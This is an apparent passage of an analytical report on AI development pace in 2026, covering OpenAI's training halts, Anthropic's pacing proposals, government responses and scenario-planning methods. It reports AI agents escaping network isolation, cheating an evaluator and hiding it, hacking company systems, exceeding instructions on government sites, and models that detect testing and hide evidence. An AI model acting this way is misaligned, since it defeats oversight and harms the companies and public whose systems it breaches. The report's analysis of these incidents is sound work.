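The reason is the executives' argument from *AI 2027*, and the models of racing partly support it, since slowing down against a committed racer often brings no advantage. But a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such rules to those of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall to a level fixed in advance, so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. A company that keeps the right to decide later loses that advantage. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including safety researchers and people who want faster AI development.

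Anthropic then looked for a pause that would bind its rivals too. On 4 June it published a report on AI that improves itself, which said that Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems. The report suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on the missile treaties. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* found that the proposal gave few specifics, beyond the conditions that the leading laboratories take part and be able to prove that they have stopped. OpenAI had taken a different view the day before, saying that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments should write the rules (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

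The two positions are compatible, but each company described a pause that someone else would have to start. The US government did intervene that month, when the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The order restricted who could use the models but left Anthropic free to build better ones.

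### OpenAI stops twice

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and passed messages between runs that were supposed to be separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a report by a UN scientific panel, add that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, but they built another within days of the evaluations restarting.

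OpenAI halted development in July, after the attack became public. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company said it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was about to finish, and slowed work on it. Critical is a threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company said it would respond by securing its research environments, monitoring more of its models' written reasoning and doing more alignment research. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the same day that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety.

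The second halt came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites that summer. At the Department of Education, they found developer keys for accessing government data, though they collected only public information. In another case, they took information that the Securities and Exchange Commission had already published and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI told reporters that it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

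Three days later Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision was about release, like OpenBrain's decision to withhold Agent-2, and didn't in itself slow research.

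How long the halts lasted is only partly clear. OpenAI must have resumed training by late September, when it stopped again, so the first halt lasted less than three months. By 19 November, less than eight weeks after the second halt, the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the shelved model. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI may have built Astra largely from training it had finished before the second halt.

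The halts aren't visible in public data either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index in November, about six points above the existing trend, or five months of progress at the usual rate. One reason is that a halt at OpenAI did nothing to stop Anthropic. Another is that postponing a training run in August would affect the models a company releases several months later. The November scores can't show what OpenAI would have released by then without the halts.

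Even so, the halts are the nearest real equivalent to the committee's vote in *AI 2027*, though they went differently. OpenBrain had circumstantial evidence against Agent-4, while OpenAI had proof that its agents had attacked another company. OpenAI stopped without a government order or a committee majority, while its rivals kept working. CFG's team had left companies that stop under their own safety policies out of its main scenarios because it doubted that any would, but in August a company slowed down for more or less that reason.

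The halts are weaker evidence about what a company would do in OpenBrain's position. OpenAI was facing pressure from lawmakers, and another escape could have hurt it more than losing a few weeks of training, so stopping may just have been good business. Its engineers could also work directly on the faults, such as gaps in network isolation. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to decide whether to stop for a problem that nobody knows how to fix, with no date for starting again. OpenAI hasn't yet faced that choice in public, nor has it had to maintain a halt while a rival pulled far ahead.

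### The call to pace the frontier

On 9 September, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought laboratories might need to slow down as AI automates research and as monitoring becomes less reliable. That week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman and Musk said they agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details were unsettled. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

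Amodei gave two reasons for a change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents would do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment.

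The plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Evaluators don't slow anyone down, but with them in place rivals could learn of cheating sooner, which a joint slowdown requires. The other two steps depend on governments. In October, OpenAI promised in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* to publish concrete proposals for pacing "soon".

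Amodei proposes a slowdown, not a pause. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI's benefits are great. OpenAI has used its power to stop, whereas Amodei says only that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That is a statement of intent with no named decision-maker, so it would fail Rosenbacke and colleagues' test for real control.

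In a follow-up essay, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and Anthropic delayed it mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment work. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had forced the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The disclosure came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, so pressure from investors evidently doesn't rule out a modest delay.

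Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency lengthen it. Once AI does much of the research, keeping the newest models out of it is the most important way to slow progress, and a waiting period does that temporarily.

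A day later, the AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though its model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The effect is so small because Anthropic continued its research in the meantime, so the postponed run can start with better methods. Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things, since a company can lose customers and prestige by releasing a model six weeks late even if the date of automated research barely changes.

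The waiting period has a larger effect. In Lifland's model, Anthropic keeping to 14 days throughout the takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. The delay is presumably longer for the second milestone because each new model has to wait before it can help build the next. The delay of 3.5 to 5 months is close to the four months that OpenBrain gains by its vote in *AI 2027*.

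These are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland calls the assumptions behind the longer wait generous. Those assumptions are that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If it didn't cover small improvements, a company could avoid the wait by releasing many small upgrades internally, none of which counts as a significant advance. Anthropic's version also has this weakness, since the company decides which models advance the frontier.

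Lifland welcomes the steps but disagrees with the strategy. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate a deal like Plan A or Plan S. If China refused, America would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei thinks a careful slowdown within the United States and its allies, with the right choices, can reduce the risk a great deal. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is.

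Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Anthropic's broader strategy. Amodei hopes to lead a "race to the top", in which a company's good practices attract staff and customers, which pushes its competitors to copy them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run that other race, and so pushes its competitors to run both. Amodei himself says the strategy also works, though less well, for a company that isn't in the lead. Anthropic could therefore fall back a little and keep some of its influence. Amodei answers that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and the postponed run is a small example.

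### What governments have done

President Trump has opposed a slowdown since the companies' chiefs first asked for one. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Later in September he told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay there. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they didn't leave the country far behind. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

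His government's actions have been a little more cooperative than his words. In the week of the remark about brakes, he and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, and the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. An agreement it calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also recommends outside evaluators across the industry. None of this limits how fast a company may improve its models. The hotline could matter later, because in the models of racing, a joint slowdown seems to depend on each side believing that the other is worried too.

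In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. It hasn't become law. In November, according to *Reason* magazine, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Sanders repeated the call for a pause in a Senate speech in early December. The narrower ban would be close to the speed limit that Amodei proposes, so a compromise between Casar and Amodei is easier to imagine than one between either of them and the President.

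Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, the signatories promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Testing could delay a release, but a company can keep every promise while improving its models at full speed. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

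## Is pace an outside force or a result of policy?

OpenAI halted training twice in 2026, yet in November the best score on Epoch AI's public index was above its trend line. People can take this as support for the view that AI progress is an outside force they can only prepare for, or for the view that nobody powerful enough has yet tried hard to slow it.

A scenario has to treat the pace of AI as either an outside force or a result of policy. In *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, the characters can change the pace, while the OECD and British scenario sets fix it before any character acts.

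### The arguments on each side

The main reason to treat pace as an outside driver is that no single person sets it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that slowing the technology would probably be good if there were an elegant way to do it. But without a "coordinated, global slowdown", Clark expects development to continue. Anthropic is one of the few companies that set the pace. If one of its founders sees the pace as mostly beyond their control, a mayor or hospital manager has much more reason to treat it as an outside driver.

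Trends have also been a good guide. The index rose by a steady 14 points a year for two years, even though America changed presidents and AI policies in that time, so a forecaster who ignored politics would have done well. Anyone writing a scenario whose pace depends on wise decisions is also tempted to write them in, as *AI 2040* openly does for America. A planner who counts on such decisions will be unprepared if they aren't made.

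The argument for treating pace as a result of policy is that AI improves because particular people choose to spend money on it. A training run won't start if a company's board doesn't fund it. Scenarios that take the pace as given leave out the options of the few people who could change it, and those people most need advice about it. Such scenarios will also be wrong if any of them act to change the pace.

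Much of this disagreement disappears if one separates the default pace of AI progress from the actual pace. The default pace is how fast AI would improve if nobody slowed it on purpose. It depends on chip prices and how hard new ideas are to find, which no president controls. The actual pace is how fast AI improves given the decisions people make. Someone can believe both that the default pace is an outside force and that the actual pace is partly a result of policy.

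### Levers for a president, drivers for a hospital

Whether pace counts as a choice also depends on who the decision-maker is. The XLRM scheme for long-term decisions, developed in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), makes this easy to see. It sorts the relevant factors into four groups: uncertainties the decision-maker can't control (X), policy levers the decision-maker can use (L), the relationships that turn both into results (R), and the measures by which people judge the results (M).

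| | An American president | A hospital planner |
|---|---|---|
| Outside uncertainties | The default pace, the difficulty of alignment, China's response | The actual pace, the tools that regulators approve |
| Levers | Limits on compute, waiting periods, treaties | Training places, equipment contracts, data systems |
| Relationships | How much a cut in compute slows research | How better AI changes the need for staff |
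| Measures | Risk of a takeover, economic growth, American influence | Waiting times, costs, patients' safety |

The planner has to take the actual pace as given. For the president, it results from the default pace combined with the levers. The head of a leading AI company is in between, because the company's own training runs are a lever and its rivals' training runs are an outside uncertainty.

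The planner can still choose well without knowing the pace. The RAND study recommends a robust strategy, one that performs reasonably well in many futures. It measures robustness by regret, the gap between what a strategy achieves in some future and what the best strategy would have achieved in that future. Suppose the planner must decide how many radiologists to train, and scores each option from 0 to 100. The scores are invented.

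| Option | Score if AI improves fast | Score if AI improves slowly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train at full scale for ten years | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| Stop training | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| Train in stages and review every two years | 50 | 65 | 15 |

If AI improves fast, stopping is best, and training in stages scores 10 points lower. If AI improves slowly, full-scale training is best, and training in stages scores 15 points lower. Although it is not the best choice in either case, training in stages is never a bad one, and the planner can choose it without estimating how likely each case is.

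A president can't read the table in the same way, because a president could choose to slow AI down, which would move the hospital from the fast column towards the slow one.

The RAND study describes three things that an adaptive plan can contain. Shaping actions are meant to influence which future happens, hedging actions limit the damage if a bad one does, and signposts are observations that show the plan needs to change. The hospital planner can hedge and watch for signposts, but a president can also shape the future, so a scenario written for presidents should include some way to change the pace.

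The study also advises analysts to err towards including futures that may prove implausible, because a plan can fail badly if the planners ruled out the future that arrives. By that advice, a scenario set should contain at least one deliberate slowdown, even if one seems unlikely. The AI Futures Project gives something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance, which is far too high to leave it out.

Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that people prefer stories that turn on one dramatic event to stories in which small changes add up. This weakness of scenarios applies particularly to branch points, such as the committee's vote in *AI 2027*. Most of a president's influence over pace comes earlier and more slowly, through permits for data centres, rules on chip exports and money for monitoring technology that takes a year or two to develop. A president who waits for the vote may not have the tools to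 carry out the decision.

### How climate scenarios separate the two

Climate researchers had the same problem, since warming depends on both how the world develops and what governments do about emissions. They solved it by treating the two separately. Five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways describe how population, technology and economies might develop this century, and by definition they contain no climate policy. Researchers then choose a level of climate forcing for 2100, a measure of how much extra energy the planet traps, and ask what policies would be needed to reach it from each pathway.

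The *SSP Study Protocol*, from IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, contains the instructions that modelling teams followed. Each pathway has a baseline, plus versions that limit forcing to 6.0, 4.5, 3.4 or 2.6 watts per square metre where applicable. Comparing a baseline with its limited versions shows the effect of policy, because the other assumptions about the world are the same. Comparing different pathways under the same limit shows how much harder that limit is to meet in some worlds than in others. In the pathway where countries become regional rivals, none of the models could reach 2.6.

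Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues (2014), in *A new scenario framework for climate change research*, pointed out that every policy scenario has to rest on assumptions about policy, and that these can change the results a great deal. They proposed writing the assumptions down in a common form with three parts: the goal, the measures governments use to reach it, and the obstacles, such as a group of countries joining the agreement late. Two studies with the same goal may arrive at very different cost estimates if one assumes a single world carbon market and the other a patchwork of national rules.

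AI scenarios could copy this almost directly. The baselines would be scenarios in which AI stalls, continues on trend or accelerates, with nobody slowing it on purpose. The policy assumptions would be a waiting period in American law, a verified deal with China, or a complete halt. Each would include specific obstacles, such as a country that joins two years late or a hidden project with 1% of the world's chips. Readers could then compare how much the same deal helps when AI advances quickly and when it advances slowly.

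The method would fit AI less well in two respects. First, a climate baseline adds up the behaviour of billions of people, none of whom is expected to change it alone, while an AI baseline depends on a handful of executives. Second, if Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks, it wouldn't be obvious whether the delay was part of the default pace or a departure from it. Scenario writers would have to say where they draw that line.

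The climate pathways also leave out the effects of climate change, although Kriegler and colleagues noted that severe warming could alter how economies develop. This omission is tolerable when the damage builds up over decades. An equivalent AI baseline would leave out incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which lead people to demand a slowdown. An AI baseline therefore can't stay free of policy for long if progress is fast enough.

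### Four things that have to be true

Pace is a policy outcome in a way that matters to a reader only if somebody can decide on it, the decision changes it, the pace does not itself force the decision, and the reader has some influence over the decision. Each of these conditions is partly met.

Companies can slow themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but the fastest developer sets the frontier. If three companies are a month apart and the leader pauses, the frontier is delayed by about a month. If the runner-up pauses too, the delay is two months. A longer delay needs an agreement that covers every close competitor, in China as well as America. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, most people who want a pause want a mutual one, and the campaign group Pause AI asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign. A few people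 could therefore decide the overall pace, but only if they agreed with each other.

The decisions that politicians have discussed most would barely change the pace. The same article suggests that the next round of American safety rules, which might require outside audits and checks on where chips are, would slow progress by perhaps another 1%, or 18 days over five years. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a similarly small amount, two or three days. Someone could reasonably conclude that governments rarely determine how fast AI advances, even though they decide many other things about it.

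Larger decisions would have larger effects, though, and these should be visible. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told the subcommittee that the companies hadn't meaningfully paced the frontier yet, whatever their leaders had promised. If they did, he said, the trend lines towards automated AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI "will bend downwards". The trend lines are a useful signpost because they don't depend on what anyone announces. A slowdown that halved overall progress would cut the index's annual rise from 14 points to 7, but the change would take several months to show.

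The most serious difficulty is that fast progress itself leads people to slow down. Amodei called for pacing because AI had sped up and a swarm of agents had attacked a company. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, September 2026) reported that members of both parties were putting forward proposals because of recent incidents. When Paul Christiano called for a pause, he warned, as Mowshowitz reports, that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. If events determine when people act, a slowdown is less a free choice than an automatic response to fast progress.

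The comparison is partly right, but people have reacted very differently to the same events. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI halted training and its rivals didn't. Faced with roughly the same pace, Amodei wants a careful slowdown but rejects a pause, Lifland wants an immediate pause, and the President wants no slowdown at all. People also choose a thermostat's setting. A law requiring a waiting period whenever a model passes some threshold would make future slowdowns more automatic, but passing it would itself be a decision about pace.

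Fast progress won't reliably trigger a slowdown either. Kokotajlo gave the senators three reasons why warning signs may become harder to notice. AIs increasingly recognise when people are testing them, their written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide the evidence. If he is right, people could stop seeing warning signs as the danger grows. Fast progress also strengthens the argument that a rival will win if anyone stops, so it can push a government towards either slowing down or racing.

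Most readers can't do much about the pace of AI. Those who vote, work at an AI company or advise a legislator have a little influence, though public anger sways the committee in only one ending of *AI 2027*. A hospital planner could sensibly treat pace as an outside force at work and as a result of policy when writing to a senator.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Many of the most quoted forecasts of AI progress apply only if nobody slows it down. One is the November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, who forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, even with the fastest version of their model, they had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one implied by METR's report at under 4%.

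Their new dates came from several methods. One extended the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and gave July or September 2027. Another extended the speed-up that programmers report and gave the middle of 2028. A third kept only the runs of their existing model that matched METR's estimate and gave a median of February 2027. None of these methods includes the chance that somebody stops AI or its developers.

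The condition is less precise than it looks because it sets no threshold for how large a slowdown must be to count as substantial. Anthropic's six-week delay surely doesn't count, but the waiting period that Amodei wants written into law probably does.

To predict what will actually happen, readers also need to know how likely a slowdown is and what effect it would have. Suppose there are 2,000 possible worlds, half with fast progress and half with slow. If nobody slows down, the chance of superintelligence by 2030 is 90% in a fast world and 30% in a slow one. People slow down in 35% of fast worlds but only 5% of slow ones, because fast progress frightens them more. A slowdown cuts the chance to 10% in either kind of world.

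| | Fast worlds | Slow worlds | All worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of worlds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Nobody slows down | 650 | 950 | 1,600 |
| Of these, superintelligence by 2030 | 585 | 285 | 870 |
| Somebody slows down | 350 | 50 | 400 |
| Of these, superintelligence by 2030 | 35 | 5 | 40 |

Superintelligence arrives by 2030 in 910 of the 2,000 worlds, or about 46%. If slowing down were impossible, it would arrive in 1,200 worlds (900 fast and 300 slow), or 60%. Among the 1,600 worlds where people could have slowed down and didn't, it arrives in 870, or about 54%.

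The last two figures both describe outcomes without a slowdown, but they cover different mixes of worlds. Removing the option to slow down leaves the mix unchanged. Selecting only the worlds where nobody slowed down excludes many of the fast ones, because those are the ones that alarmed people. Only 650 of the remaining 1,600 worlds, or 41%, are fast, compared with half at the start. If people were equally likely to slow down in both kinds of world, both figures would be 60%.

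The AI Futures Project's dates resemble the 60% figure, because its models project what happens when nobody interferes. A prediction market that cancels all bets if governments impose a pause would produce something like the 54% figure. Both could be right, but a reader who took the market's number as the speed of AI left to itself would underestimate that speed. The difference also affects how people should judge the forecasts later, because if 2030 arrives and nobody has chosen to slow down, that is mild evidence that the world was a slow one.

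The effect of a slowdown is easy to misjudge in the same way. Of the 400 worlds that slow down, 330, or about 83%, would otherwise have had superintelligence by 2030. Slowing down reduces that to 10%, a cut of about 73 points. Comparing the 54% with the 10% gives a cut of only 44 points, because 350 of the 400 worlds that slow down are fast. Hospitals face the same problem when they evaluate a drug that doctors give mainly to the sickest patients. Patients who take the drug do worse than everyone else, even though it may be saving their lives.

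New evidence of fast progress should change the overall forecast less than it changes the forecast that assumes no slowdown. Suppose someone reads METR's report and concludes that 80% of worlds are fast, instead of half. Their forecast assuming no slowdown rises from 60% to 78%, but their overall forecast rises only from 46% to 55%, because they now expect slowdowns in 29% of worlds instead of 20%. If people slowed down in about three-quarters of fast worlds, the news wouldn't change the overall forecast at all, but nothing in 2026 suggests that governments respond that reliably.

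The example simplifies a lot. Real worlds aren't only fast or slow, and a slowdown that begins in 2029 and ends after six months would have far less effect than one that cuts the chance to 10%. But the example does show which figure each person needs. The hospital planner should use the 46%, which already includes other people's decisions. A president who is deciding whether to slow down should start from 60% and ask how far a slowdown would lower it, because the 46% already includes some chance that the president chooses to slow down.

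### Do race stories make races likelier?

Published scenarios can influence the outcomes they describe, because some of their readers help decide what happens. Saffron Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI at Anthropic, raised this objection in an online post soon after *AI 2027* came out. She called accurate prediction of AI outcomes "highly counterproductive for good outcomes" because it makes people feel that the future simply happens to them.

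Huang expanded on this in a conversation published as Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She compared it to venture capital, where investors fund a product because everyone expects it to win, and the money then helps it win. A friend of hers in AI safety had found the scenario depressing, and she doubted that discouraging such people was useful. Her interviewer said that bets on the next Pope can't change the result, because outsiders have no part in the vote, but that forecasts of an easy win for Hillary Clinton in 2016 may have kept some Clinton supporters at home. The interviewer admitted that nobody can prove the claim about Clinton.

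Others make the charge about racing in particular. The notes to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, a podcast episode about US-China relations, list *AI 2027* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* as scenarios that "hyperstition the race". A hyperstition is a fiction that becomes true because people act on it. In this case, Americans read that China is close behind and refuse to slow down, and Chinese officials read that Americans refuse to slow down.

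*Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence* (Pethokoukis, 2025) recounts the strategist James Schlesinger's argument that a mistaken forecast led the United States to race during the Cold War. American analysts assumed that Soviet planners thought as they did and concluded that Moscow was far ahead in long-range bombers and missiles, so the United States built quickly to close a gap that didn't exist. Soviet planners had put their effort into shorter-range weapons, because the German invasion of 1941 had taught them to fear an attack from Europe. Similarly, if a scenario leads officials to believe that China is two months behind when it is really much further back, they could refuse a slowdown that America had time for.

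By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied that the team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to influence events that much. They planned to publish recommendations later, which would make more sense to people who already understood where things were heading by default. They also preferred a broad public conversation to persuading a few powerful people. Huang thought Kokotajlo underrated his influence, and that the team should have waited to publish the forecast and recommendations together.

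The scenario's defenders can point out that its two endings show people had a choice, but Huang had read both and wasn't reassured. The story reaches October 2027 without showing any earlier point at which somebody might have acted differently, and then the fate of humanity depends on a 6–4 vote. She found it bleak to have "two random people who determine the fate of the universe". She wanted the story rewritten around the points where people could change the outcome. Her interviewer suggested something like a choose-your-own-adventure book, in which readers could see where different actions lead.

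Her criticism applies most strongly to how *AI 2027* presents its choice. A branch shows readers that a different outcome is possible, but not how anyone could bring it about unless the author explains why the votes changed. *AI 2040*, fifteen months later, came much closer to what Huang wanted. Its president picks among five plans, and it describes in detail what each would require. But three of the five plans still involve racing or sabotage, so the danger of encouraging a race remains, as Kokotajlo partly conceded to Richard Ngo.

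In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance said he had read one of these scenarios, telling the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." The guest was Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had interviewed that month in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat 2025). Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

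Some readers took this as proof that the scenario had failed, since Vance, its most powerful reader, immediately brought up the race with China. Others thought it remarkable that a vice president would discuss a pause, after a decade in which officials in Washington had treated new technology as a contest with Beijing. Vance's answer doesn't show which effect was larger, because he might have said the same thing without reading the scenario.

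After reading the same two endings, Pethokoukis still wanted American companies to keep pushing forward, with no pause in advance. But the scenario made him more interested in talks between Washington and Beijing, which he wanted to start at once, about what each side would do if superintelligence came close. He also suggested public exercises in which officials act out the decision. The scenario's effect on pace probably depends a good deal on what its readers already believe.

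By the time *AI 2040* appeared, Kokotajlo and his coauthors were writing with officials in mind. Kokotajlo told Axios that the right policy was worth recommending even to people who would probably ignore it. Less than three months later, he testified before a Senate subcommittee. He told the senators there was about a 50% chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028, and asked them to intervene to delay it. He didn't say whether the 50% accounted for the possibility that they would intervene.
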